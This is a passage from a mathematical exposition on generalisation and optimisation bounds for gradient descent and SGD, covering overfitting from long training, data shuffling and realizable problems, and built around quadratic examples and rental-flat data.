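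This loss depends on n but not on η or T, so for a given sample size the same problem is bad at every long horizon. The quadratic lacks this property. If we build it for a horizon of 100 and train for 10,000 instead, GD reaches the ERM and stops there, with an expected excess risk of 100/(2n), or 0.005 for 10,000 flats. Including ηT in the quadratic's formula makes the algebra exact, but overfitting can occur even when the loss is not built for a known horizon.

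### Stochastic gradient descent that draws at random

SGD that draws an example at random from the sample at every step follows

w_{t+1} = (1 − 1/T)·w_t − η·z_{i_t}.

Fix the sample and average over the draws only. Every sign in the sample is equally likely to come up, so the expected value of z_{i_t} is z̄, and the expected path of SGD is exactly the path of GD. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function at the average:

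E[F(w_{T+1}) | S] ≥ F(E[w_{T+1} | S]).

The right-hand side is the population risk of GD on the same sample. Averaging over samples shows that the expected excess risk of SGD is at least that of GD, which is 0.20·ηT/n. If we instead averaged over samples before applying Jensen's inequality, the expected parameter would be 0, and the inequality would show only that the excess risk is nonnegative.

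Zhang and colleagues stop at this lower bound. For the quadratic we can also calculate what Jensen's inequality discards, namely the scatter of SGD around the path of GD. Unrolling the recursion gives

w_{T+1} = −η·[z_{i_T} + (1 − 1/T)·z_{i_{T−1}} + … + (1 − 1/T)^{T−1}·z_{i_1}].

For a fixed sample the draws are independent, and each has variance 1 − z̄², which is almost 1. The squares of the weights add up to about T·(1 − e^{−2})/2, or 0.43T. The variance of the last iterate is therefore about 0.43·η²T, and dividing by 2ηT turns this into excess risk:

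E[F(w_{T+1})] − F(w⋆) ≈ 0.20·ηT/n + 0.22·η.

The second term comes from the random draws alone and would remain even if the sample were perfectly balanced. It has the same form as the extra η in the upper bound for SGD. The two terms are about equal at T = n, the number of steps in one pass. For a fixed horizon, the sampling noise matters less and less as T grows beyond n. With 10,000 flats and a horizon of 100, SGD with 10,000 steps of size 0.01 has an expected excess risk of 0.0042, about half of it from the draws. With a million steps of size 0.0001, the risk is 0.0020, nearly the same as for GD. For the average of the iterates, the formula is 0.068·ηT/n + 0.084·η.

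### Stopping too early

The other term of the upper bound, 1/(ηT), decreases with training. To show that it too is necessary, take away the signs and begin away from the minimum. Every example now has the loss

f(w; z) = w²/(2ηT),

and the algorithm starts at w_1 = 1. (This is the same as starting at 0 with the minimum at 1.) Since all examples have the same loss, GD and SGD take identical steps, no overfitting can occur, and the sample size plays no role. Each step multiplies w by 1 − 1/T, so the last iterate is (1 − 1/T)^T ≈ 0.37, with excess risk of about 0.068/(ηT). The average of the iterates is 1 − (1 − 1/T)^T ≈ 0.63, with excess risk of about 0.20/(ηT).

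With curvature λ, the excess risk of the last iterate is about (λ/2)·e^{−2ληT}. This is largest at λ = 1/(2ηT), where it is about 0.092/(ηT). A much larger curvature is easier because GD converges faster. With curvature 1 and step size 0.1, for example, each step shrinks the distance to the minimum by a tenth, so GD finishes within a few dozen steps. A much smaller curvature is also easier, because the starting point is already nearly as good as the minimum. Zhang and colleagues add a second coordinate with curvature 1, but the bound comes entirely from the flatter one.

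### Adding two instances

One instance gives a lower bound of order ηT/n and another gives one of order 1/(ηT). The simplest way to prove a lower bound of the order of their sum is to choose the instance with the larger bound for the given η, T and n. This works because the instance may depend on these values, and the larger of two numbers is at least half their sum.

For the quadratic we can do better and start the noisy version at w_1 = 1. Its last iterate is

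w_{T+1} = (1 − 1/T)^T − ηTz̄·(1 − (1 − 1/T)^T).

When we square this and average over samples, the mixed term disappears, because z̄ has mean zero. The expected excess risk is about

0.068/(ηT) + 0.20·ηT/n.

For the average of the iterates, the two constants swap, giving 0.20/(ηT) + 0.068·ηT/n. The average lags behind the last iterate, so it is less well trained but has also fitted less of the noise. The table shows results for both the last iterate and the average, next to the two terms without constants, for n = 10,000 and large T. Each row uses the quadratic built for its own horizon.

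| Horizon ηT | 1/(ηT) | ηT/n | Expected excess risk, last iterate of GD | Expected excess risk, average of GD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0070 | 0.0200 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0027 | 0.0027 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0200 | 0.0070 |

When ηT is below √n, which is 100 here, optimisation error dominates and the agency should train for longer. Above √n, overfitting dominates. Because of constants, the best horizon is about 58 for the last iterate and 172 for the average, with an expected excess risk of 0.0023 in both cases. The biased coin already shows that no horizon can do better than order 1/√n. The quadratic also shows that the bound grows tenfold for every factor of ten by which ηT is too large or too small.

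Most pairs of instances do not fit into one coordinate so neatly, so the general method is to give each instance its own coordinates and add the losses. With w = (u, v) and f(w; z) = f_1(u; z) + f_2(v; z), the gradient with respect to u does not involve v, and vice versa. GD therefore runs separately on each part, and the two excess risks add up. The combined problem has a larger slope and a larger distance between the starting point and the minimum. If the two parts have equal slopes and equal distances, both quantities grow by a factor of √2, which can be removed by rescaling the problem, with the loss of a constant factor in the bound.

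Kale and colleagues use this method to combine their ηT/n instance with another one, for losses with kinks, on which GD does badly for a different reason. They then lay a grid over the possible step sizes and numbers of steps, build one copy of the kinked instance for each grid point, and average the losses of all the copies. Whatever η and T the user picks, some copy on the grid nearly matches them, so GD does badly on this single problem for every η between 1/n² and 1 and every T up to n³. The number of copies is only of order log² n, but the bound is weaker by a factor of log⁴ n. For n = 10,000 this factor is above 7,000, so the combined instance is informative about rates for very large samples but gives no useful bound for the agency's 10,000 flats.

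### The same gap for every order of the data

GD and SGD with random draws have different excess risks on the quadratic, but the same expected generalisation gap. The gap at any w is F(w) − F_S(w) = −z̄w, and its expected value at the last iterate is 0.63·ηT/n for both methods. GD's excess risk is only about a third of this gap because it is the sum of three terms that partly cancel. In units of ηT/n, these are the generalisation gap (0.63), the optimisation error (0.07) and the ERM's empirical risk minus the best population risk (−0.50), which add up to 0.20. SGD's random draws add 0.22·η to the optimisation error and leave the other two terms unchanged.

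The agreement between the gaps holds much more widely. In *Select without Fear*, Nikolakakis, Karbasi and Kalogerias (2023) study gradient methods that use a batch of m examples at each step. The rule for choosing batches may be random or fixed in advance, but it cannot depend on the data. This covers GD, SGD with random draws, and fixed or shuffled orders. For convex, smooth losses with slope at most 1, they prove that the expected gap of the last iterate is at most 2/n times the sum of the step sizes, and that no rule can guarantee less than a quarter of this. With a constant step size η, the worst-case expected gap after T steps is therefore between ηT/(2n) and 2ηT/n.

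Dropping the quadratic term leaves f(w; z) = zw, with z a fair random sign, and makes it easy to see why the rule for choosing batches does not matter. The final parameter is minus the sum, over all steps, of the step size times the average sign in the batch. The expected gap is the expected value of −z̄w, where z̄ is the average sign in the training set. The product of z̄ and any batch average has expected value 1/n. The expected gap is therefore exactly ηT/n for every batch size and order, which is within a factor of two of both bounds.

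The proof of the upper bound compares the run on the sample with n other runs, each on a copy of the sample with a different example replaced. At a given step, only m of the n copies have a different batch, and for each of these the step differs by at most 2η/m. The average distance between the runs therefore grows by at most 2η/n per step. Uniform stability concerns the worst choice of example, and it can fail here. Nikolakakis and colleagues consider SGD that goes through the data K times in a fixed order, with a step size that decreases during each pass and returns to η_1 at the start of the next. On the loss zw, replacing the first example can change the result by 2Kη_1, however large the sample is. The average over all examples remains small because the later ones are used with smaller steps.

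The lower bound on the gap does not carry over to the excess risk, which is zero on the fair coin. Nikolakakis and colleagues conclude that random batches have no advantage over deterministic ones for the worst-case gap, and that the batch rule mainly affects the optimisation error. The quadratic fits this description, but the batch rule can have a large effect on its excess risk. When T is much smaller than n, most of the error of SGD with random draws comes from the noise of the draws.

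### The objection that the parameter travels too far

Overfitting in these examples requires the parameter to move far from 0. On the quadratic, the typical distance between GD's last iterate and 0 is 0.63·ηT/√n. For the excess risk to reach constant order, ηT must be of order n, which makes the parameter of order √n. With 10,000 flats and ηT = n, the distance is about 63. There, the loss on a single example is typically tens of units above or below zero, while the excess risk is only 0.2. Burla and Livni therefore attribute the overfitting to the problem rather than to GD.

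Whether they are right depends on which problems GD has to solve. If the best parameter may lie anywhere between −√n and √n, no method can learn, so GD does no worse than other methods in failing. This is because, on an interval of half-width R, the biased coin gives every method an excess risk of at least R/(4√n) for one of its two directions, and at R = √n this is 1/4. But Zhang and colleagues start within a constant distance of w⋆, and learning is then possible without any projection. The upper bound for one-pass SGD uses the distance from the starting point to w⋆ and a limit on the gradients along the path, which on the quadratic never exceed 2. With η = 1/√n, one-pass SGD therefore has an excess risk of order 1/√n on the quadratic, while GD with a horizon of order n has constant excess risk.

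The objection is stronger when the user knows that w⋆ is within a distance of 1 and projects onto [−1, 1]. The population risk of the quadratic is then at most 1/(2ηT), so its excess risk falls as the horizon grows, and the instance no longer shows any harm from long training. Adding coordinates does not restore the harm. If z is a random vector of length at most 1 with mean zero, the gap of the loss with linear term ⟨z, w⟩ is −⟨z̄, w⟩, where z̄ is the sample mean. In the unit ball this gap is at most the length of z̄, which is typically no more than 1/√n. Burla and Livni give the same reason why noise that is linear in w cannot by itself make all ERMs fail, whatever its distribution.

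At the horizon ηT = √n, however, the parameter does not travel far. With as many steps as one pass takes, T = n, and the usual step size η = 1/√n, the last iterate of GD is −0.63·√n·z̄, which has a standard deviation of 0.63 for every n. For SGD with random draws the standard deviation is 0.91. Projection makes little difference. GD moves steadily in one direction on this loss, so projecting onto [−1, 1] only stops it at the boundary, which happens in about 11% of samples and lowers the expected excess risk from 0.20/√n to 0.16/√n. The same is true at shorter horizons, where the parameter stays closer to 0. The objection therefore weakens the lower bound only beyond the crossover, where the unprojected risk grows like ηT/n.

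For GD that stays in the unit ball, showing overfitting at longer horizons takes a more elaborate instance. Burla and Livni construct one in 6n dimensions. When ηT exceeds √n, its excess risk is at least of order √(ηT/n^{1.5}) with probability at least one half. This bound is of order 1/√n at ηT = √n, as the quadratic's is, but it grows more slowly and reaches constant order at ηT = n^{1.5} instead of n. For 10,000 flats and a horizon of 1,000, the expression is 0.03, against 0.1 for ηT/n. Burla and Livni's losses have kinks, and they state that their bounds do not apply to smooth losses. For smooth losses in the unit ball, Hardt and colleagues' upper bound of order ηT/n still holds when ηT exceeds √n, but the quadratic cannot be used to show that it is tight there.

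## The same quadratic when the data are shuffled

In practice, SGD rarely draws each example independently. It usually goes through the sample in a random order, so each pass uses every example exactly once. Random reshuffling draws a new order for every pass, while single shuffling reuses the first order. Incremental gradient descent uses a fixed order, such as the order of the agency's files. K passes over n examples take T = nK steps.

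HaoChen and Sra (2018), in *Random Shuffling Beats SGD after Finite Epochs*, gave the first proof that shuffling helps after a finite number of passes. They assumed strong convexity, meaning that the average loss curves upwards at least as much as a quadratic with some curvature μ > 0. Their error bound is of order 1/(nK)² + 1/K³, compared with 1/(nK) for random draws. Shuffling is therefore better once K exceeds about √n, or 100 passes for 10,000 flats. Both rates, and the lower bounds that follow, are for the optimisation error, meaning the error on the training objective F_S.

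### A sum that is always zero

Keep the quadratic with random signs, but let its curvature be any λ > 0:

f(w; z) = λw²/2 + zw.

Suppose exactly half of the n signs in the sample are +1 and half are −1. The empirical risk is then λw²/2, which is minimized at 0. Without the curvature, a pass would change the parameter by −η times the sum of the signs. That sum is zero in every order, so the parameter would end each pass where it began. An anti-concentration bound such as Paley–Zygmund doesn't help here, because the sum is not random.

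The calculation for balanced samples extends to any sample, because the gradients at the empirical minimiser always add up to zero. If the average sign is z̄, the minimiser is −z̄/λ, and the same calculation describes the distance from that point, with z_i − z̄ in place of z_i.

Safran and Shamir (2019), in *How Good is SGD with Random Shuffling?*, get a lower bound from the curvature instead. Each step multiplies w by q = 1 − ηλ before it adds the new sign, so by the end of the pass the early signs have shrunk and the late ones have not. If z_(i) is the sign at step i, a pass that starts at w ends at qⁿw − ηX, where

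X = z_(n) + q·z_(n−1) + … + q^{n−1}·z_(1).

X has mean zero, but its square does not. To calculate the mean square we need the average product of two different signs. If one sign is +1, the other n − 1 contain n/2 − 1 of the same kind and n/2 of the opposite kind, so the product has mean −1/(n − 1). Write P for the sum of the squared weights and Q for the sum of the weights. Then

E[X²] = P − (Q² − P)/(n − 1) = (nP − Q²)/(n − 1).

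By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is zero only if all the weights are equal, which happens only when the curvature is zero. When ηλn is small, it is about (ηλ)²n³/12. Safran and Shamir prove that it is always at least a constant times the smaller of n³(ηλ)² and 1 + 1/(ηλ).

### Four flats by hand

Four flats, two of each sign, have six equally likely orders. Flipping every sign turns three of these orders into the other three and reverses the sign of X. For ηλ = 0.1, the weights from the first step to the last are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. For ηλ = 0.5, they are 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

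| Order of the signs | X for ηλ = 0.1 | X for ηλ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −, −, +, + | 0.361 | 1.125 |
| −, +, −, + | 0.181 | 0.625 |
| +, −, −, + | 0.019 | 0.375 |
| Mean square, shuffled | 0.054 | 0.599 |
| Mean square, four random draws | 2.998 | 1.328 |

Grouping equal signs together increases the error most, while placing them symmetrically barely increases it. Shuffling reduces the mean square by a factor of 55 with the small step but only 2.2 with the large step, because the last flat then has more weight than the other three combined.

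### From one pass to many

Over K passes, the pushes −ηX are independent under random reshuffling and partly cancel. Under single shuffling, every pass repeats the same push, so the pushes add up. The worst fixed order puts all signs of one kind first, which gives X its largest possible value, about ηλn²/4, in every pass.

The table shows the optimisation error that remains on the quadratic once the starting point no longer matters, when ηλn is well below 1. The last column is for 10,000 flats, λ = 1, 10 passes and η = 1/(λnK) = 0.00001.

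| Order of the examples | Remaining error | Rate at η = 1/(λnK) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws | η/4 | 1/(λnK) | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| New shuffle each pass | η³λ²n²/48 | 1/(λnK³) | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| One shuffle for all passes | η²λn/24 | 1/(λnK²) | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Worst fixed order | η²λn²/32 | 1/(λK²) | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |

No other step size does much better. If η is far below 1/(λnK), the parameter is still near its starting point after K passes. If η is larger, every entry in the second column grows. Safran and Shamir use this trade-off to prove lower bounds for every constant step size, and for the three shuffled orders these bounds have the rates in the third column. The fixed order beats random draws only if K is larger than about n, or about 10,000 passes for the agency.

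Their bound for random reshuffling has a second term, 1/(λ(nK)²), which is larger than the first when K exceeds n. It comes from a sample in which half the examples have the curved loss λw²/2 + w and half have the straight loss −w. Before each curved example in a pass, SGD has on average used slightly more straight examples than curved ones, because the curved example cannot precede itself. The parameter is therefore slightly too far to the right, and the curvature pulls it left. Over a pass, this produces a small drift that reshuffling does not remove, and the parameter settles near −η/2 instead of 0.

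### Losses that are not quadratic

*Closing the convergence gap of SGD without replacement* (Rajput, Gupta and Papailiopoulos, 2020) proves a matching upper bound for quadratics in any dimension. It also shows that the advantage of fresh shuffles does not extend to other smooth, strongly convex problems, where the lower bound for random reshuffling is of order 1/(nK²), the same as for a single shuffle.

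A loss whose curvature changes at 0 is enough to produce this. *Random Reshuffling for Smooth Convex Optimization* (Liu, 2026) uses n − 2 examples whose loss has curvature β to the left of 0 and β/2 to the right. The other two examples have opposite slopes, −s and s. If SGD uses slope −s first, the parameter jumps right by ηs and stays on the right until SGD uses slope s. In the opposite order, it spends the same time on the left. Meanwhile, the n − 2 examples pull it back towards 0, twice as hard on the left as on the right. Averaged over the two orders, each pass therefore ends slightly too far right.

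By a rough calculation, the resting point for small steps is about ηs/7. Liu sets s to √(n/2) times a constant, which keeps the average squared gradient at the minimum fixed as n grows. The error is then of order βη²n, as it is for a single shuffle on the quadratic. Reshuffling before every pass does not help, because the drift is in the same direction each time.

### Why ill-conditioned problems need many passes

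So far one curvature has set both the speed of training and the size of the noise. Real problems have steep and flat directions, and the ratio κ = L/μ between the largest and smallest curvature is the condition number. Give the quadratic two coordinates, one with curvature μ and one with curvature L. The flat coordinate needs η to be at least about 1/(μnK), or K passes will not bring it near its minimum. In the steep coordinate ηLn is then κ/K. For large n the formula for E[X²] gives

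(shuffled error)/(error with random draws) = 1 − (2/r)·tanh(r/2), with r = ηLn.

For κ = 100, the steep coordinate behaves as follows.

| Passes K | r = κ/K | Shuffled error as a share of the error with random draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 98% |
| 10 | 10 | 80% |
| 100 | 1 | 7.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.08% |

When r is large, the first examples in a pass stop affecting the parameter long before the pass ends. Only the most recent examples matter, and a short stretch of a shuffled list is nearly the same as independent draws, so the cancellation over a whole pass does not help.

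Safran and Shamir prove this limit for random reshuffling in *Random Shuffling Beats SGD Only After Many Epochs on Ill-Conditioned Problems* (2021): with fewer than about κ passes, it cannot converge faster than SGD with random draws. Cha, Lee and Yun (2023), in *Tighter Lower Bounds for Shuffling SGD*, determine what happens on either side of the threshold. For smooth convex losses with a strongly convex average, the last iterate under random reshuffling has a worst-case error of at least order

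L/(μ²nK²) if K is above a constant times κ, and 1/(μnK) if it is below.

The bound for many passes is κ times larger than the one by Rajput and colleagues, and it matches the known upper bounds up to logarithmic factors. Shuffling thus improves on random draws by a factor of about K/κ in the worst case, compared with about 12(K/κ)² on the quadratic. At κ = 100 and K = 1,000, these factors are 10 and 1,200.

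Cha and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order L/(μ²n²K²) for every choice of orderings, including those that depend on the data. The GraB algorithm, which uses the gradients from one pass to choose the ordering for the next, attains this rate in n and K.

### Results for few passes

The lower bounds leave open whether shuffling with few passes is at least as good as random draws. Most upper bounds treat a pass as one step of gradient descent plus a small error, which requires the parameter to barely move during the pass. Kim, Cha and Yun (2025), in *Incremental Gradient Descent with Small Epoch Counts is Surprisingly Slow*, noted that for fewer than κ passes nobody had proved the rate 1/(μnK) beyond a restricted class of quadratics.

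They studied fixed orders, where the error can be very large after few passes. Suppose the agency's files list all the cheap flats before the expensive ones. With η = 1/(μnK), the table's formula η²λn²/32 applies to any coordinate whose curvature λ is at most about μK. At λ = μK, which is possible when K is below κ, the error is of order 1/(μK), n times the rate for random draws. This agrees with the lower bound of Kim and colleagues for examples that all have the same curvature. If the curvatures differ between examples, the error can be of order κ/μ until K exceeds about √κ.

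They also prove that some fixed order beats random draws once nK is large enough compared with κ² and the dimension, but the proof shows only that such an order exists.

For random reshuffling, Liu (2026), in *Random Reshuffling Dominates Stochastic Gradient Descent*, settled the question for smooth convex losses without assuming strong convexity. If D is the distance from the starting point to the minimum and σ² the average squared gradient there, the error of the average iterate is at most of order

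D²/(ηnK) + min{1, ηnL}·ησ²

for step sizes up to a constant times 1/L. Earlier proofs needed steps n times smaller. With random draws the factor min{1, ηnL} is absent, so reshuffling is never worse by more than a constant. The proof follows SGD step by step and compares each run with another in which two examples of the pass have swapped places. The longer paper, *Random Reshuffling for Smooth Convex Optimization*, adds lower bounds of the same order for both methods, using the two-sided curvature described above. It also shows that a version of reshuffling that restarts from its own average reaches the missing rate of 1/(μnK) on strongly convex problems, up to a logarithm.

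With the best step size for each method, reshuffling is strictly better only when K exceeds nL²D²/σ². If L, D and σ all equal 1, the agency would have to make more than 10,000 passes for reshuffling to be better.

### What this means for new data

These bounds control only the optimisation error, one of the three parts of the excess risk. On the quadratic we can see exactly how much it contributes. After long training the parameter is −z̄/λ plus a deviation that depends on the order of the examples. For a random sample the expected excess risk is then

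1/(2λn) + optimisation error.

The first part is the excess risk of the ERM, and no ordering can reduce it. For 10,000 flats and λ = 1 it is 0.00005. After 10 passes, random draws add 0.0000025, so switching to reshuffling lowers the excess risk by about 5%. Sorted files add 0.0003, which makes the excess risk about seven times as large. The agency should therefore shuffle sorted files, but it gains little by choosing shuffling over random draws. The gain is also small for convex problems in general. Reshuffling beats random draws only after about n passes, when the optimisation error is of order 1/n, far below the 1/√n lower bound that the biased-coin problem gives for every method.

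SGD can also have a large optimisation error and a small excess risk. *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Koren, Livni and colleagues, 2023) constructs a convex loss with kinks on which one pass with η = 1/√n leaves an optimisation error that does not shrink as n grows. Since the pass uses each example once, its excess risk is still at most of order 1/√n. The parameter does much worse on the training data than on new data, so a large negative generalisation gap offsets the optimisation error.

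For K shuffled passes on losses with kinks, the optimisation error has a proven lower bound of order n^(−1/4)·K^(−3/4). Random draws achieve 1/√(nK), so shuffling is worse for the training objective whenever K is well below n. After one pass over 10,000 flats, the two rates are 0.1 and 0.01, up to constants. The population risk behaves differently in later passes. Vansover-Hager and colleagues show that on losses with kinks it can reach a constant after the second pass.

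## Data that one solution fits perfectly: where optimisation error dominates

Suppose the city sets rents by a formula that is linear in the measurements, so one weight vector w⋆ predicts every rent exactly. The learning problem is then realizable, meaning that w⋆ minimises the loss on every example. For smooth losses, the best possible rate improves from 1/√n to 1/n, and nobody has yet shown that long training does harm.

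### Why random signs do no damage here

On the quadratic with random signs, each example has its own minimum at −ηTz, so examples with opposite signs disagree. At w⋆ = 0 every gradient still has length 1. In a realizable problem every example's gradient is zero at w⋆, and it is small wherever the loss is nearly minimal:

‖∇f(w; z)‖² ≤ 2β·(f(w; z) − f(w⋆; z)).

A β-smooth loss has a small gradient near its minimum, because a gradient step of size 1/β lowers the loss by at least ‖∇f‖²/(2β), and the loss cannot fall below its minimum. If β = 1 and a flat's loss is 0.0002, its gradient has length at most 0.02. The sampling noise therefore shrinks as training succeeds, instead of pushing the parameter with constant strength.

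This inequality also improves the fresh-sample argument for one-pass SGD. With β = 1 it replaces the term η² by 2η² times the excess loss on the current example, which the linear term absorbs if η is below 1. The result is

E[F(w̄)] − F(w⋆) ≤ ‖w_1 − w⋆‖²/(2η(1 − η)n).

With η = ½ and a starting distance of 1, this is 2/n. For 10,000 flats that gives 0.0002, compared with 0.01 for general convex losses. Attia, Schliserman and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, call this rate classical and credit it to Srebro and colleagues (2010) and Ma and colleagues (2018).

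A bound on the expected excess risk gives only a weak guarantee for unlucky samples. By Markov's inequality, the excess risk exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ, so it exceeds 100 times its mean in at most 1% of samples. *Taming the Tails of Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Interpolation Regime* (Galli, Parletta and Paudice, 2026) reduces the factor 1/δ to log(1/δ), which is about 4.6 at δ = 1%, apart from constants.

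### The part of the error that no method can avoid

To show that 1/n is the limit, Zhang and colleagues use 2n coordinates and the loss

f(w; z = i) = ½w_i², with i drawn uniformly from 1, …, 2n.

The population risk is ‖w‖²/(4n). A sample of n examples misses about 61% of the coordinates on average, and a gradient method never changes those coordinates. If every coordinate starts at 1/√(2n), the starting point is at distance 1 from the solution, and the missed coordinates leave an excess risk of about 0.15/n.

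As stated, the bound of 0.15/n covers only gradient methods, because a method that always outputs 0 has zero excess risk on this problem. The bound extends to every method if the minimum in each coordinate is instead at 1/√(2n) or −1/√(2n), chosen by a fair coin, and the starting point is 0. The sample then contains no information about the signs of unseen coordinates, and no guess for them has a smaller average error than guessing 0.

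### A slow coordinate that drags the others

The term 1/n involves neither η nor T. For the dependence on training, Zhang and colleagues start from a loss with two coordinates,

f(x, y) = ½(√α·x − y)², with α = 1/(ηT),

and run GD from x = 1, y = 0. Let r = √α·x − y be the mismatch. A step of GD is

x_{t+1} = x_t − η√α·r_t

y_{t+1} = y_t + η·r_t.

Since √α is small, x decays slowly while pulling y away from zero. This alone does no harm, because the loss is zero on the whole line y = √α·x and GD reaches that line quickly. With η = 0.1 and T = 1,000, α is 0.01 and each step shrinks the gap between y and √α·x by about 10%. GD stops near x = 0.990, y = 0.099, with essentially no loss.

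The construction becomes harder when y is slow as well. Zhang and colleagues therefore give every example its own y-coordinate:

f(w; z = i) = ½(√α·x − y_i)², with i drawn uniformly from 1, …, n.

Here w consists of x and y_1, …, y_n. The point w = 0 minimises the loss on every example, so the problem is realizable. The gradient on example i can change only x and y_i, and since GD averages over n examples, each y_i moves at 1/n of its former speed.

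Suppose the sample contains every i exactly once. All the y_i then stay equal, and the mismatch follows

r_{t+1} = (1 − 1/T − η/n)·r_t.

The population risk is r²/2. After T steps it is about

(1/(2ηT))·e^{−2−2ηT/n}.

For 10,000 flats and a horizon of 1,000, x falls to 0.39, each y_i rises to 0.0019, and the excess risk is 0.000055. On such a sample the empirical risk is the same function as the population risk, so all of the excess risk is optimisation error.

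Zhang and colleagues derive their bound of order ηT/n² from the size of the y_i, which grow to order √(ηT)/n. But the mismatch is larger than the y_i while ηT is below n. In the example, y_i²/2 is 0.0000018, a thirtieth of the excess risk.

### Copies until one sample is perfect

A sample of n draws from n values rarely contains each value exactly once. The probability is n!/nⁿ. For n = 5 it is

5!/5⁵ = 120/3,125 = 3.84%.

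For larger n, the probability of a perfect sample is close to √(2πn)·e^{−n}, by Stirling's formula. Zhang and colleagues take the sum of m independent copies of the loss. Each copy has its own n + 1 coordinates, and every example contains a separate draw of i for each copy. With m of order eⁿ/√n, the expected number of copies with a perfect sample is about 1. For n = 5, this requires 26 copies, and the probability that at least one of them is perfect is 1 − 0.9616²⁶, or 64%. For 10,000 flats, the number of copies required has more than 4,300 digits.

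The proof has a gap because its starting point depends on the sample. It starts x at 1 in the perfect copy and at 0 in all the others, which nobody can do before seeing the data. Starting every copy at the same value doesn't help. The total distance to w⋆ must stay bounded, so each x would be only 1/√m, and the perfect copy would contribute almost nothing.

A single copy with x = 1 repairs the proof without relying on an unlikely sample. In a typical sample, about 37% of the y_i never appear, so they stay at 0. Each step multiplies x by at least 1 − 1/T, so x is still at least about 0.37 at the end. The unseen coordinates alone then contribute an expected excess risk of at least about 0.025/(ηT), at every horizon.

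Once ηT is far above n, GD removes the mismatch on the perfect sample exponentially fast, and the risk of the averaged iterate also falls faster than 1/(ηT). Zhang and colleagues' claim that this sample gives a bound of order 1/(ηT) in that regime is therefore wrong. Their theorem still holds, because the flat noiseless quadratic used to show the effect of stopping too early is realizable and gives the 1/(ηT) bound at every horizon.

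### Optimisation error sets the rate until ηT reaches n

Zhang and colleagues state two lower bounds, which hold for GD and for SGD with random draws:

Ω(1/(ηT) + 1/n + ηT/n²) if ηT is at most of order n,

Ω(1/(ηT) + 1/n) if ηT is larger.

When ηT ≤ n, we have 1/(ηT) ≥ 1/n ≥ ηT/n², so the three terms sum to between one and three times 1/(ηT), and the flat quadratic alone is enough to prove the bound. Optimisation error determines the rate until the horizon reaches n, whereas with random signs it did so only until √n.

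For SGD the known upper bound is due to Lei and Ying (2020):

E[F(w̄)] − F(w⋆) = O(1/(ηT) + η/n + ηT/n²).

For GD, Zhang and colleagues derive the same bound with 1/n in place of η/n. The upper and lower bounds agree up to constants when ηT is at most n, but not when it is larger. The table gives both bounds for GD with n = 10,000, omitting constants.

| Horizon ηT | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
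| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0101 |
| 1,000 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
| 10,000 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 100,000 | 0.00011 | 0.0011 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |

At ηT = n², the upper bound is of constant order while the lower bound is 1/n. The lower bound doesn't show that the ηT/n² term in the upper bound is necessary, because its own ηT/n² term is proved only at horizons where that term is negligible.

### Where the growing term comes from

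The growing term comes from comparing two runs on samples that differ in one flat. For smooth losses in general, this comparison gave ηT/n. The runs move apart only in the roughly T/n steps that use that flat. Each of these steps adds at most η times the combined length of the two gradients to the distance between them, and the squared length of a gradient is at most 2β times the loss. The training losses over the whole run add up to at most order 1/η, however large T is, and one flat's share of that sum is of order 1/(ηn).

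The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this into a bound on distance. The square of a sum of T/n gradient lengths is at most T/n times the sum of their squares, so the squared distance between the runs is at most of order

η² · (T/n) · 1/(ηn) = ηT/n².

For smooth, non-negative losses, the generalisation gap is at most of the order of the training loss plus the squared distance between the two runs. The Cauchy–Schwarz step is tight only if the gradients on the differing flat keep about the same length throughout training. If they shrink quickly, the distance stops growing and the bound is too pessimistic. Even if the runs separate, both may end at parameters with low population risk.

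### The conjecture that long training is harmless

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that GD and SGD reach the rate 1/n even as ηT goes to infinity, and they prove it in two special cases. In one dimension, every step moves w towards w⋆, and w never passes w⋆ if η is at most 1. The population risk is convex with its minimum at w⋆, so it never increases. It is of order 1/n at a horizon of n and therefore remains at most of that order.

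With two coordinates, w can move closer to w⋆ while the risk rises. Let 10% of flats have the loss ½(0.1x − y)² and 90% the loss ½y², and start at (x, y) = (1, 0). If a sample contains only the first kind, GD moves to about (0.990, 0.099). Its distance to w⋆ = 0 falls from 1 to 0.995, but the population risk rises from 0.0005 to 0.0044. Such a sample has probability 10^{−n}, so the example does not refute the conjecture. For a sample to miss the second kind with constant probability, that kind could make up at most about 1/n of all flats. The risk could then rise by at most order 1/n, so a counterexample needs a subtler mechanism than a missing kind of flat.

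The other case is linear regression with exact rents, in any dimension. Using a theorem of Srebro and colleagues (2010), Zhang and colleagues obtain

O(1/(ηT) + log³n/n),

which does not grow with ηT. Linear predictors with bounded weights have an empirical risk close to the population risk everywhere at once, so it does not matter how the algorithm reached its answer. The logarithm makes the bound weak at ordinary sample sizes. For 10,000 flats log³n/n is 0.078, worse than the 0.01 that holds without realizability, and it falls below 1/√n only at about 25 million examples. As a statement about rates it still narrows the search. A single copy of Zhang and colleagues' instance is itself a noiseless linear regression, so no amount of training can make GD overfit on it by more than this.

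Vansover-Hager and colleagues criticise Zhang and colleagues for allowing unbounded loss values, which in general make a problem unlearnable. This objection is weaker here than it was for random signs, because the parameter cannot travel as far. On realizable data, a gradient step leaves w⋆ where it is, and for η up to 2/β it never increases the distance between two parameters, so GD and SGD never get further from w⋆ than they started. With β = 1 and a starting distance of 1, the excess risk is at most ½ throughout training.

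The conjecture still seems to be open. Vansover-Hager and colleagues list the population risk of multi-pass SGD with smooth losses among their open questions, and the general upper bounds published in 2026 keep the growing term. *Algorithmic Stability I* (2026) gives a bound for GD that falls with more steps, but only if the empirical risk satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. This condition requires the squared length of the gradient to be at least a fixed multiple of the optimisation error, which rules out very flat directions. On the perfect sample above, the largest such multiple is 2/n, which tends to zero as n grows.

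### Low noise, momentum and variance reduction

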